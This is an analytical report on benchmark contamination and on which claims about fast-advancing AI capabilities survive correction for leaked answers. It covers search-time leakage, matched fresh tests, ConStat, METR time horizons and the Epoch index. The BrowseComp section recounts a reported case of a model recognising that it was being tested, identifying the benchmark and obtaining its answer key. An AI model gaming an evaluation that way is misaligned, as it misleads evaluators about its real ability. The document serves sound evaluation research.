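Wang and colleagues report that leaks can inflate performance by up to 4%, citing HLE. The figure seems to come from comparing the full HLE score (24.8%) with the score on questions where no suspicious web address appeared (20.8%). But suspicious addresses did not reliably help the agent, and on two of the six tests it did worse on the questions where one appeared. The detector found actual answers to only three of the 149 HLE questions. Even if the agent would have missed all three without those answers, they raised its score by only about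 2 percentage points.

There is little doubt that the agent used the answers it found. In MedQA, its provisional answer was correct in 8% of cases at the step where it found the leaked answer, and in 90% at the next step. (The researchers counted a step without a provisional answer as wrong, which exaggerates the jump.)

The results also varied by agent. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of the first 100 MedQA questions, Step Deep Research for nine and Valyu Deep Research for none. But Gemini scored 97% with search off and 99% with it on, so the leaks could have added very little to its score.

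Despite its clean result elsewhere, Valyu had a leakage rate of 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from abstracts in the medical database PubMed. This is probably because Valyu searches PubMed instead of the general web. The leakage is less serious than it sounds, because an agent that finds the abstract has obtained material that the usual version of PubMedQA provides.

### The BrowseComp case

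BrowseComp, an OpenAI benchmark, asks for facts that are hard to find online. An agent has to search the web to do well, so evaluators cannot turn search off. In March 2026, Anthropic published an account of unintended solutions by Claude Opus 4.6. In the case that attracted the most attention, the model worked out that it was taking a test, identified the test as BrowseComp and obtained the stored answers (OECD, *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key*, 2026).

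The effect on the published scores was small. Anthropic checked the results again with a better detector, and Anthropic did the same for Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| Model and setup | More cases found | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, one agent | 3 | 83.97% | 83.73% |
| Opus 4.6, several agents | 11 | 86.81% | 86.57% |
| Sonnet 4.6, one agent | 9 | 74.72% | 74.01% |
| Sonnet 4.6, several agents | 11 | 82.62% | 82.07% |

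Anthropic marked the newly found single-agent cases as wrong. That probably corrects too much, because a model that came across an answer might also have solved the question without it. For the multi-agent setups, Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran the affected questions. Opus 4.6 still got eight of its 11 right, and Sonnet 4.6 got five. The corrections cover only cases that the original detector had missed, so they do not show how common unintended solutions were overall.

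Most search-time contamination happens when a model comes across an answer in its search results. It is more worrying for measuring progress when a model recognises a test and searches for the answers, because more capable models may find them more often. Exposure to answers would then rise from one model to the next even if no new answers leaked, and search skills would seem to improve faster than they had.

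Evaluators can make it harder for models to find answers online during a test. When Anthropic evaluated Claude Fable 5.1 on HLE with web access, it blocked sites known to discuss the test and let the model open only addresses that had already appeared in the conversation, such as in search results or on pages the model had read. Claude Opus 5 then reviewed every transcript, and Anthropic marked an answer as wrong if it confirmed that the model had taken the answer from a page about HLE. Fable 5.1 scored 65.0% with tools and 60.9% without.

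BrowseComp-Plus goes further by replacing the live web with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Every agent also searches the same material, so differences between search engines do not affect the comparison. But its questions come from BrowseComp, and models may already know many of the answers. With no web access, MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% of BrowseComp and Kimi K2.6 solved 62% of the Chinese version, according to The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*. These scores may reflect both memory of the test and ordinary knowledge of the facts it asks about. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), the study that produced these figures, tries to keep its own test dependent on search by regularly adding questions about recent events.

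## Estimating how much of a subject's gain comes from exposure

Most published scores come from tests that have been public for years, and nobody can remove those questions from models that have already trained on them. Researchers can still try to estimate how much the exposure raised the scores. Methods that sort the old test's questions, such as the estimated performance gain and Anti-Hack scores, have trouble separating memorization from differences in difficulty. A matched fresh test, which is a new test with the same content and difficulty, avoids the sorting. A model's score on the old test minus its score on the new one estimates the inflation.

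### Matched fresh tests

GSM1k, an early example of a re-created benchmark, replaces GSM8K's problems with new ones. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reports that some models' accuracy dropped by up to 8% on GSM1k. MMLU-CF similarly tests general knowledge with new multiple-choice questions and a private test set.

The hard part is showing that the new questions match the old ones. *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) sets four statistical tests for this and calls a new question set a "retro-holdout" when it stands in for questions the original makers could have held back. Its example, Retro-Misconceptions, mirrors one category of TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions about common false beliefs. It was the first retro-holdout to pass all four tests, and the project used it to measure score inflation in 20 models. Retro-Misconceptions works only for models with a training cutoff before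 January 2024.

Test makers can avoid this difficulty by keeping some questions private from the start. The medical safety benchmark in *First, do NOHARM* (2025) has published 30% of its cases and keeps 70% private. To see what contamination would look like, its developers deliberately exposed two models to the published cases and expert answers, one through its prompt and the other through training. Both models scored almost perfectly on the public cases and clearly worse on the private ones. Comparing scores on the two sets can therefore reveal heavy exposure, though lighter exposure would be harder to detect.

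Rewording the old questions costs much less than writing new ones, but it does not produce a matched fresh test. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor’s New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, tried 20 ways of updating five benchmarks on ten models. They measured two things:

- **Fidelity:** how often an uncontaminated model gets the same result, right or wrong, on the old and updated versions of a question.
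- **Resistance:** how often a model's result on the updated question stays the same after it trains on the original.

No method did well on both fidelity and resistance. On MMLU, replacing words with synonyms gave a fidelity of 0.94 but a resistance of only 0.89, hardly better than the 0.88 for the unchanged test. Asking a language model to write new questions that test recall of related facts raised resistance to 0.97, but fidelity fell to 0.66.

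Low fidelity matters less for comparing subjects because only the average difficulty of the questions matters. Two sets of unrelated questions can have the same average difficulty even though a model gets different ones right. But Sun and colleagues also found changes that would shift the average. One update turned "At what age can you vote?" into a question about the United States and kept the old answer, that it depends on the country.

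### Fresh questions in tax law and medicine

*Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) introduces new versions of SARA, a test of tax law in which a model either decides whether a statement about a taxpayer follows from the statutes or calculates the tax. The new versions change the figures in the cases, in the statutes or in both, and a program that encodes the law computes the new answers.

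With their results, we can compare progress on old and new questions. The table gives accuracy in percent for two OpenAI models. The first task includes only the statements that require arithmetic, and the new questions are those with changed case figures.

| Task | Questions | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a statement | Original | 80 | 98 | 18 |
| | New | 82 | 85 | 3 |
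| Calculating the tax | Original | 42 | 80 | 38 |
| | New | 38 | 76 | 38 |

On the new questions, 15 of the 18 points disappear for the first task and none disappear for the second. If exposure explained the first result, it is odd that the second task shows no sign of it, since both tasks come from the same dataset.

A difference in difficulty might explain the first result. The false statements in the new version differ from the correct tax by only about 1–5%. If the original ones were further off, a model that calculated the tax roughly correctly could reject them but would struggle with the new ones. The calculation task does not have this problem, because the model has to produce the exact amount.

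There is some evidence for exposure too. Kordjamshidi and colleagues tested whether models could pick out SARA's original wording from close paraphrases. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were the worst at this, and their scores on the first task held steady on the new questions, while stronger models' scores fell from 95–99% to 83–86%. But GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 started at only 80%, so their scores had less room to fall. The calculation result is uncertain as well. With only about 100 cases, the difference between its two gains has a standard error of about 9 points, and changing the statutes instead of the cases gives a difference of 10 points rather than zero.

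In medicine, a newer test may not be comparable to the older one, and models may already have seen its questions. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested 14 models on questions from MedQA and from MedBullets, a set of clinical cases posted online since April 2022. Every model scored 5.5 to 16.2 points lower on MedBullets, but those gaps alone don't show that MedQA scores are inflated.

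However, the researchers also asked models to reconstruct questions from the answer options alone. Qwen 3.7 Plus succeeded on 29.4% of MedBullets questions and 26.8% of all the questions tried, so the newer test was no less familiar. Smaller models also lost more on MedBullets than larger ones (12.3 points against 7.7), as one would expect if the test is simply harder.

On average, models scored 7.4 points higher on the questions they could reconstruct, or 14.5 points higher when they had to answer without seeing the options. Nananukul and Kejriwal point out that easy questions may also be easier to reconstruct. Even if memory explained the whole 7.4 points, it would add only about 2 points to the total multiple-choice score of a model that could reconstruct 27% of the questions. The figure could be higher if the model had also memorized questions it failed to reconstruct.

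### Using reference models to correct for difficulty

Two tests of unequal difficulty can still be useful if enough other models have taken both. Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, use those models to work out what score on the old test would be normal for a model with a given score on the new one. The method has four steps:

1. Score a set of reference models on both tests. Dekoninck and colleagues used 20, plus an imaginary model that guesses at random.
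2. Rank the scores on each test, pair those of equal rank, and fit a smooth curve, H, through the pairs.
3. Use the curve to convert the audited model's score on the new test into an expected score on the old one.
4. Subtract the expected score from the actual one:

   δ = score on old test − H(score on new test)

In one illustration, a model scores 60% on the new test, which predicts a score of 37% on the old one. It actually scores 72% on the old test, so δ, the difference between the actual and predicted scores, is 35 points. Repeating the calculation on random resamples of the questions and reference models shows how likely such a gap is to arise by chance.

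To check how far the model's performance carries over, the new test can be a rewording of the old one, a set of new questions of the same kind, or a different benchmark for the same skill. In a trial on models that the researchers had deliberately contaminated, ConStat detected 98% of those whose gains did not carry over to new questions of the same kind. The best rival method detected 71%, even with help that would not be available in practice. ConStat also found signs of contamination in well-known models of the time, including Mistral 7B and Llama 3 70B.

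For comparing subjects, though, the method has a serious weakness: it misses inflation that all models share. Suppose exposure adds 10 points to every model's score on an old mathematics test, including the reference models' scores. The curve will shift as if the old test were 10 points easier, and δ will be zero for every model. Dekoninck and colleagues accept contaminated reference models because they make the method less likely to flag a clean model as contaminated. But shared inflation distorts a comparison between mathematics and history. ConStat can correct for it only if the reference models are clean in both subjects, for example because their training ended before the old tests came out.

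Checking many models also produces false alarms. *MathConstruct* (2025) compared 12 models' scores on original and reworded mathematics problems. One model, o1-mini, scored 4.0 points higher on the originals, with a margin of error of 3.6. That difference would be significant if only one model had been tested, but it is not significant after correcting for the 12 tests.

### Giving every model the same practice first

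A matched fresh test removes the benefit of remembered questions but not the benefit of practice. A model that has trained on thousands of similar problems will do better on both the old test and the fresh one, so the difference between the two scores will not measure the effect of that practice. To account for practice, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues proposed "train-before-test", which gives every model the same training on the task before comparing them.

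In the original version, the models learn from worked examples. Wang and Heckel point out that suitable examples can be hard to find, since AIME has no official training set and MMLU's is mostly reading comprehension. They also found that the choice of examples affects the result. When they trained one small model on 1,000 examples from each of four collections, its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points.

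Their 2026 reinforcement learning version needs only one question with a known answer, because the model then practises on the benchmark's own questions and the training treats the model's most common answers as correct. Starting from a different question moved the MATH-500 score by less than 1 point. Models initially ranked very differently on GSM8K and MathQA, two tests of mathematical word problems, but the two rankings mostly agreed once every model had practised this way.

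Wang and Heckel checked whether practising on a test's own questions makes models overfit to them. They let models practise on half of MATH-500, then compared their scores on the two halves. The scores were almost the same, so the models had not overfitted.

That check doesn't rule out older contamination. If a model memorized an answer during its original training, that answer will often be its most common one, and the practice will reinforce it. Train-before-test therefore evens out practice but doesn't remove the inflation from exposure. Running it on matched fresh tests would address both.

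This would be harder in subjects tested by essays, because essays have no most common answer to reward. Evaluators also need to be able to train the models, which rules out many commercial ones.

### The estimate for two subjects

With an old test and a matched fresh test in each subject, the effect of exposure on a comparison of progress takes two subtractions:

excess gain = gain on the old test − gain on the fresh test

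distortion = excess gain in subject A − excess gain in subject B

This extends the difference-in-differences method, with the fresh test as the control. The table applies it to the earlier example, in which mathematics and history both improved by 5 points but exposure grew much faster in mathematics.

| Subject | Gain on old test | Gain on fresh test | Excess gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 11.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
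| History | 5.6 | 5.0 | 0.6 |
| Difference | 5.4 | 0.0 | 5.4 |

The distortion is 5.4 points, which is the whole of mathematics' apparent lead.

The accuracy of the result depends on how closely each fresh test matches the difficulty of the old test it replaces. The mathematics tests can be harder or easier than the history tests. A constant gap in scores between the old and fresh tests would cancel out when their gains are compared, but the same improvement usually produces a different gain on a harder test. In a standard model of test scores, an improvement that raises a score from 50% to 73% on one set of questions raises it from 10% to 23% on a much harder set. Comparing those gains would suggest 10 points of inflation where there was none.

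The fresh tests also have to be new to both models. If the newer model has seen some of the fresh questions, its gain on them will be too large and the excess gain too small.

Finally, scores must have room to rise. GPT-5 scored 98% on the original SARA statements, so a successor could gain at most 2 points there, however many answers it had memorized. If it gained 5 points on the new statements, the excess gain would be negative.

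### How many questions this takes

The estimate combines eight scores: two models on two tests in each of two subjects. Each has some random error, and the errors add up. If different questions go into each of the eight, and n is the number of questions in each group, the variance of the estimate is:

variance = 8 × p(1 − p) ÷ n

Suppose accuracy is about 70% in every group and the aim is to detect a distortion of 5 points (d = 0.05). The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm, which brings in the constants 0.84 and 1.96:

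n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 8 × 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 5,300

That makes about 42,000 questions in all. Giving both models the same questions halves the number to write, and it also makes the estimate more precise. Models tend to find the same questions hard, so if a test happens to contain too many hard ones, both scores fall and much of the error cancels out of the gain. If ρ is the correlation between the two models' results on the same questions, the number needed per test falls to 5,300 × (1 − ρ):

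| Correlation (ρ) | Questions per test |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5,300 |
| 0.3 | 3,700 |
| 0.5 | 2,600 |
| 0.7 | 1,600 |

Few tests are that large. MedQA, for example, has 1,273 questions. With four tests of that size and a correlation of 0.5, evaluators could reliably detect only distortions of about 7 points or more. They would have only a slightly better than even chance of detecting the 5.4-point distortion in the example.

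Writing enough fresh questions would also be expensive. Sun and colleagues put the cost of GPQA's 448 expert-written questions at more than $120,000, or about $270 each. At that price, two fresh tests of 2,600 questions each would cost about $1.4 million.

Even these numbers may be too low, because they are based on the assumption that the questions are independent. Many tests contain blocks of questions on one topic from one source. Paquin and Jain (2026) argue in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* that this makes MMLU's effective sample size closer to its 57 subjects than to its 14,042 questions.

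### Online and offline proofs in QEDBench

It takes less work to compare questions within one test according to whether their answers are online. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) did this for 272 university-level proof problems. The researchers reworded problems from textbooks and exams, then had an AI research agent search the web for solutions. It found solutions to 88 problems and none for 126. The researchers left out the other 58 as unclear. Human experts then graded proofs by five models on a scale from 0 to 1.

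The average score was 0.826 on problems with online solutions and 0.809 on the rest. The gap of 0.017 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.32), and no individual model had a significant gap.

The gaps within areas of mathematics pointed in both directions:

| Area | Online score minus offline score |
|---|---|
| Complex analysis | +0.17 |
| Discrete mathematics | +0.10 |
| Abstract algebra | +0.01 |
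| Probability | −0.10 |
| Combinatorics | −0.19 |

Many of these gaps come from very few problems. Complex analysis had four problems with online solutions and two without. To judge whether the gaps varied more than chance would allow, Gonzalez and colleagues used this approximation:

expected variance of the gap ≈ σ² × (1/n_on + 1/n_off)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores, and n_on and n_off are the numbers of problems with and without online solutions in an area. The paper reports an expected variance of 0.006 and an observed variance of 0.011, and describes the two as closely aligned.

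The observed figure is nearly twice the expected one, so that description is generous. But the expected figure may be too low. An average area had about 10 online and 14 offline problems, and with the paper's σ of 0.28 the formula gives about 0.014. The lower figure would make sense if σ referred to each problem's average score across the five models, which should vary less. Either way, chance is a reasonable explanation for the mixed pattern.

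The study found no evidence that exposure distorts comparisons between these areas, but it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Even in abstract algebra, with 21 online problems and 20 offline ones, the margin of error is about 0.17 if σ is 0.28. Some offline problems may also have been seen in training, since a textbook's solutions can be in training data without turning up in a web search. The two groups were not matched for difficulty, so easier offline problems could hide a benefit from exposure.

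### An audit of MMLU by model family

Paquin and Jain looked for questions on which different families of models perform differently despite similar overall ability. They used the results of 1,000 open models on all of MMLU and sorted the models into ten bands by overall ability. Within each band, they compared each family's results on a question with those of Llama models. If two families are equally able overall but one does much better on a question, something other than overall ability must affect the result.

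The share of questions flagged was 42.9% for Mixtral models, 44.9% for Solar and 30.2% for Yi. In all three families, the share was 7.2 to 7.5 percentage points higher in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) than in other subjects.

Uneven exposure could produce this pattern. If one developer's training data contained a set of physics questions and another's did not, those questions would be unusually easy for the first family. But there are several other possible explanations:

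- **Different strengths:** About 78% of MMLU is outside STEM, so two models with the same overall ability can differ in mathematics. A family that was better at mathematics than its overall score suggested would stand out on many STEM questions.
- **Training material:** Some developers use more code or scientific text than others, which can build real skill in particular topics.
- **Practice:** Many models on public leaderboards have had further training on mathematics problems, which would help with some kinds of STEM question more than others.
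- **Notation:** Models split numbers and formulas into tokens in different ways, which can make the same calculation easier for one family than for another.
- **Related models:** The 1,000 models come from only 50 combinations of base family and size. A quirk of one base model can therefore appear in many of its descendants and look like a consistent pattern.

Wrong answer keys are a less likely cause. In the part of MMLU that other researchers had rechecked, 4.7% of STEM questions had errors, compared with 7.0% of non-STEM questions.

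The audit does not report which family each flagged question favours or whether it appears in training data, so the extra 7 points cannot be used to estimate inflation. Searching the families' training data for the flagged questions would be a useful next step. If they were no more likely to appear there than the other STEM questions, exposure would be an unlikely explanation. But the developers of Llama, Mixtral, Solar and Yi have not published that data.

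## Which claims about the fastest-advancing capabilities hold up

Few subjects have the matched old and new tests needed to correct score gains for contamination, so claims about which capabilities are advancing fastest rest on other evidence. The best-known claims come from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Both rely heavily on public benchmarks. But in 2026 models also solved problems that nobody had solved before, so leaked answers cannot explain those results.

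### METR's time horizons across domains

METR measures a model's ability by its 50% time horizon, the length of task that it completes in half of its attempts. Task length is defined as how long skilled people take. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compares how quickly the horizon doubles in different domains, using scores on existing benchmarks and, for self-driving, data on Tesla's software.

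| Domain | Test | Doubling time | Evidence of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mock AIME, MATH | 2–6 months (Mock AIME about 3) | One Qwen model completed over half of MATH-500's questions word for word |
| Science | GPQA | 2–6 months | One ERNIE model recited a third of the main set |
| Contest programming | LiveCodeBench | 2–6 months | Two older models had excess drops of about 9 points at their cutoffs |
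| Software and AI research | METR's own tasks | About 4 months | Some tasks are private |
| Computer use | OSWorld, WebArena | Similar, from a much shorter horizon | Not measured in the studies above |
| Self-driving | Tesla data | About 20 months | No test questions to leak |

The fastest domain in the table has a public test and the slowest has no test questions at all, which is the pattern that exposure would produce. To see whether exposure could account for it, we need METR's formula. If s is the model's success rate on tasks of length t, and h is its horizon, then:

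ln(s ÷ (1 − s)) = β × log₂(h ÷ t)

The slope, β, describes how strongly a task's length predicts its difficulty for models. Where METR had only a total score for a benchmark, it assumed a β of about 0.6.

If exposure raises a model's score from 60% to 68% on a test whose tasks are all the same length, the estimated horizon becomes about 1.5 times too long, an error of 0.58 doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, that error equals a little over two months of progress.

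Exposure would need a much larger effect to create the gap between mathematics and self-driving. Over two years, a 3-month doubling time gives 8 doublings and a 20-month one gives 1.2. To produce the extra 6.8 doublings, exposure would have to raise a true score of 50% to 98%, correcting 97% of the model's wrong answers. But the gap between doubling times of three and four months is only one doubling in a year, which exposure could produce by raising a score from 50% to 65%. That requires c·m of about 0.29. METR's data therefore support the claim that mathematics and software have advanced much faster than self-driving, but not a ranking of mathematics, science and code.

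Results on METR's own tasks are also evidence against exposure as the main cause. Some of these tasks are private, yet the doubling time of about four months is in the middle of the range for the public tests. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says it runs open models only through providers that keep no data, to protect the private tasks.

The choice of β can distort a comparison as much as exposure can. If the true value for a benchmark is 1.2 and the analyst assumes 0.6, the formula gives twice as many doublings as there were, so a six-month doubling time looks like three months. METR found that the approximate method made progress look too fast on LiveCodeBench, where β is well above 0.6.

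Equal doublings may not represent equal progress either. Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). They estimated from the data how difficulty rises with task length instead of assuming a straight line, which improved predictions on held-out tasks. Difficulty barely rose as task length increased from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

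This matters for computer use, where METR estimated horizons of about two minutes, roughly one fiftieth of those in mathematics and software. If difficulty follows the same curve there, a modest gain in ability could increase the horizon tenfold.

Individual horizons are also imprecise. METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, a range of about 3.5 doublings. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks in the original suite had estimated lengths of one to four hours, the range in which the best models' horizons fell in 2025. Exposure to just one of those tasks could change the success rate in that range by 7 percentage points. METR now calls estimates above 16 hours unreliable.

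### How inflation enters a composite index

Many claims about the pace of AI rest on composite scores that combine several benchmarks. In the simplest kind, each component has a fixed weight, and the inflation carries over in proportion:

inflation of the index = sum of (weight × inflation of each component)

*Capability Indexes Methodology*, from the independent model tester Artificial Analysis, describes indexes for fields such as law, healthcare and finance. Each index weights a set of capabilities by how often real tasks in that field require them. Suppose exposure to leaked questions adds 8 points to one component, which has a weight of 30% in a finance index and 10% in a legal one. The finance index would rise by 2.4 points and the legal index by 0.8, even if neither contains a leaked question about finance or law.

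The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has no fixed weights. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, it covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, including six FrontierMath, MATH and AIME-style sets and many programming tests. None of the benchmarks appears to test only law, history or medicine, though MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam include questions on those subjects. The trend in the index is therefore little evidence of how fast models are improving in them.

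Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is its slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch estimates all three from the scores. A benchmark's weight in a model's capability estimate is roughly proportional to:

α² × s(1 − s) ÷ σ²

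Here, s is the model's score and σ is the benchmark's noise. Steep, reliable benchmarks count most, and benchmarks where a model scores near 0% or 100% count little. For a leading model, this limits the effect of old, widely copied tests such as GSM8K, because almost every recent model does well on them. Exposure matters more on tests with scores in the middle of the range.

For example, suppose a model's capability estimate depends on ten equally noisy tests, four of them in mathematics. Each test has a slope of 0.1, and the model's true score on each is 60%. If exposure raises its mathematics scores to 68%, each of those tests overstates its capability by 3.5 ECI points, and the combined estimate is 1.4 points too high. If the mathematics tests are twice as steep, their share of the total weight rises from 40% to 73%. But on a steeper test, the same increase in score corresponds to a smaller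 increase in capability, so the combined error is still about 1.3 points.

The index also does not reveal inflation that all models share. If exposure gives every model the same advantage on a benchmark, the fitting procedure lowers the benchmark's estimated difficulty and leaves the models' estimated capabilities unchanged. ConStat misses shared inflation for much the same reason. But if exposure grows from one generation of models to the next, it appears in the index as faster progress. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that developers can optimize for particular benchmarks, which would make the index overestimate some models.

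Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* says that Epoch's separate indices for mathematics and software engineering cannot show long-term differences in progress between the two subjects, because Epoch scales each index to rise at the pace of the general index. If a model's mathematics score is higher than its general score, that means only that the model is unusually good at mathematics compared with other models. If every model improved rapidly in mathematics and slowly in software, the two indices could still rise at the same pace.

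The choice of benchmarks can change the apparent pace too. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd compares Epoch's index with a version that Anthropic built from its own tests. Outside estimates put Claude Mythos on trend in Epoch's version, but in Anthropic's it represented about six months of progress in two months. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's version includes more coding and agent tasks, while mathematics has more influence at the top end of Epoch's.

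### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Epoch AI reports that the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The figure for non-reasoning models is 6 points a year.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. It found none on the fourth, WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning code with no outside tools and only five attempts. Epoch suggests that developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on such restricted conditions, though it had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models.

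The three measures that sped up are not independent, because the ECI's current benchmarks include METR's time horizons and most of the tests in the mathematics index. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the apparent acceleration in the ECI and the time horizon could come from a measurement problem common to both.

Exposure is unlikely to be that problem. In the ten-test example, exposure alone would add 8 ECI points a year only if it raised a true score of 60% to 77% on all ten tests in the first year, and raised scores by more in later years. That would require a c·m of 0.42 in every subject, even on tests that had just come out. Rising exposure may have added to the acceleration, but it probably did not cause most of it.

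Practice is a more plausible cause of the acceleration. Epoch notes that the speedup is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers have deliberately worked to improve models and computers can check the answers. It warns that other subjects may not have sped up similarly. The evidence therefore supports faster progress in mathematics and programming since 2024, but not in every subject.

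### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). They are launching a research organization, STABL, and plan to test AI agents regularly on long, messy tasks through a project called CRUX. In the first results, agents attempted open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers.

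Exposure could make such a gap look larger than it is, since verifiable tests are often public and widely copied, while a new research project has no answer key. But METR found that its agents did substantially worse on the same tasks when it judged their work as a whole than when a program checked it. The agents had the same exposure under both methods, so a difference in exposure cannot explain the drop.

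The claim that the gap is growing has less support. Showing growth requires repeated measurements of both kinds of task, and CRUX has so far produced only its first. Paper acceptance is also a coarse measure, because an agent's papers could improve a great deal and still be rejected. Kapoor and colleagues intend to repeat the tests with newer models.

### Mathematics problems with no answers to leak

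Models have recently solved mathematical problems that had no solution in any training data. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

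The exposed share c is zero for a problem like this. The model's training data certainly included a lot of related mathematics, but learning from that material is ordinary learning and doesn't count as contamination.

Alpöge guided the work, so the proof does not show what Claude could have done alone. But in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), Anthropic reports that an internal Claude model found, without human input, the core of a faster method for a standard logic problem. The method refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that many results in computer science relied on.

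Famous proofs show the best that models can do, but OpenAI's work on a large set of problems gives a better idea of how often they succeed. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that an unreleased model attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt each. Retraction Watch reports that OpenAI posted solutions or progress on 372 of them, or about 9%.

Results on new contest problems support the same conclusion. *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (AFP, 2026) reports that systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, earned perfect scores at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Only seven of the 666 human contestants did as well, according to NDTV.

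None of this shows how the rate of improvement in mathematics compares with that in another subject. For that comparison, an earlier model would have to attempt the same 4,000 problems, and the other subject would need a set of equally difficult ones. Law and history also have unsolved problems, but no program can confirm a new interpretation of a statute or a new account of a war within a day. Some of mathematics' visible lead therefore comes from how easy its successes are to recognize.

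### New questions in physics, forecasting and code

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a leading expert about a day or less. The model got 49 right, or 98%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 90% to nearly 100%. Several of its answers looked wrong at first because the human solutions contained errors.

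Astra's score of 49 out of 50 is strong evidence of ability in physics, though only on well-defined problems with a single correct answer. It does not show how fast that ability has grown. A future model could beat this score by only one question, so the test will be most useful for comparing Astra with older models.

Forecasting is one of the few ways to measure progress over time on questions that cannot have leaked. Metaculus, a forecasting site, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals led by only 0.26 points per question on questions from May to August 2026, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small that spring but had been 20 points a year earlier.

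The human team serves as a control because both teams answer the same questions, so a harder set should lower both scores. Nobody knows the outcomes in advance, either. The lead could still have narrowed because the human forecasts got weaker or the software around the models improved. But its fall from 20 points to almost none in a year is good evidence that rapid progress extends beyond mathematics and code.

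Recent coding tests try to measure whether the work is useful as well as whether it runs. In October 2026, Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, launched FrontierCode 2.0, which grades a model's changes to a software project by whether the project's maintainer would accept them. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a score of 49.1% for Fable 5.2, the best result in its comparison. That is far below the 80.9% that an earlier model reached on SWE-bench Verified, but the two tests have different tasks and standards, so the difference does not measure score inflation.

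Studies of working programmers avoid leaked answers because the work is new. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had told them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise. According to MIT Sloan (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%.

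These studies confirm that models are useful for real programming, but they cannot show how much benchmark scores would have risen without contamination. Output also depends on managers' targets, how many people use the tools and how quickly colleagues can review the code, so a model could become twice as capable without doubling the number of releases.

### Are there comparable tests in law, medicine and history?

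To show that mathematics is advancing faster than law, medicine or history, researchers would need to give the same older and newer models fresh questions in each subject. The available tests fall short of this in different ways.

| Subject | Test | What it offers | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | SARA with altered tax cases | New figures and recalculated answers | Legal questions that do not reduce to a calculation |
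| Law | CLERC | Dated citations to court cases | Material after 2019 |
| Medicine | NOHARM | A private set with 70% of its cases | A published trend across model generations |
| Biomedicine | Three tests based on PubMed | Dated articles up to 2025 | Clinical decisions |
| Patents | USPTO | Dated patents up to 2024 | Newer material and legal argument |

The 12 datasets that Thomas and colleagues used include the three PubMed tests and the patent test. In these four tests, a model must assign subject headings to an article, identify the role of a passage, write a summary within set limits, or classify a patent. None of the 12 is a history test, and the closest is StreamingQA, the news test.

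The altered tax cases provide the most direct comparison of gains. On the new questions, GPT-5 improved on GPT-4.1 by a large margin at calculating tax but only a small one at checking statements. Progress on a legal task can therefore be very fast when the task requires an exact number, but the result is weak evidence of progress in interpreting contracts or weighing precedents.

*Variable names provide priors* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models outside the usual question-and-answer format by having them predict numerical values in 20 datasets from nine scientific fields, including biomedicine, chemistry and engineering. Given 100 examples, the models did about as well as specialized statistical methods. The result held on the six datasets released after all five models' training cutoffs, so memory of the data alone cannot explain it. The study shows real ability in several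 sciences, but it does not measure how much newer models have improved.

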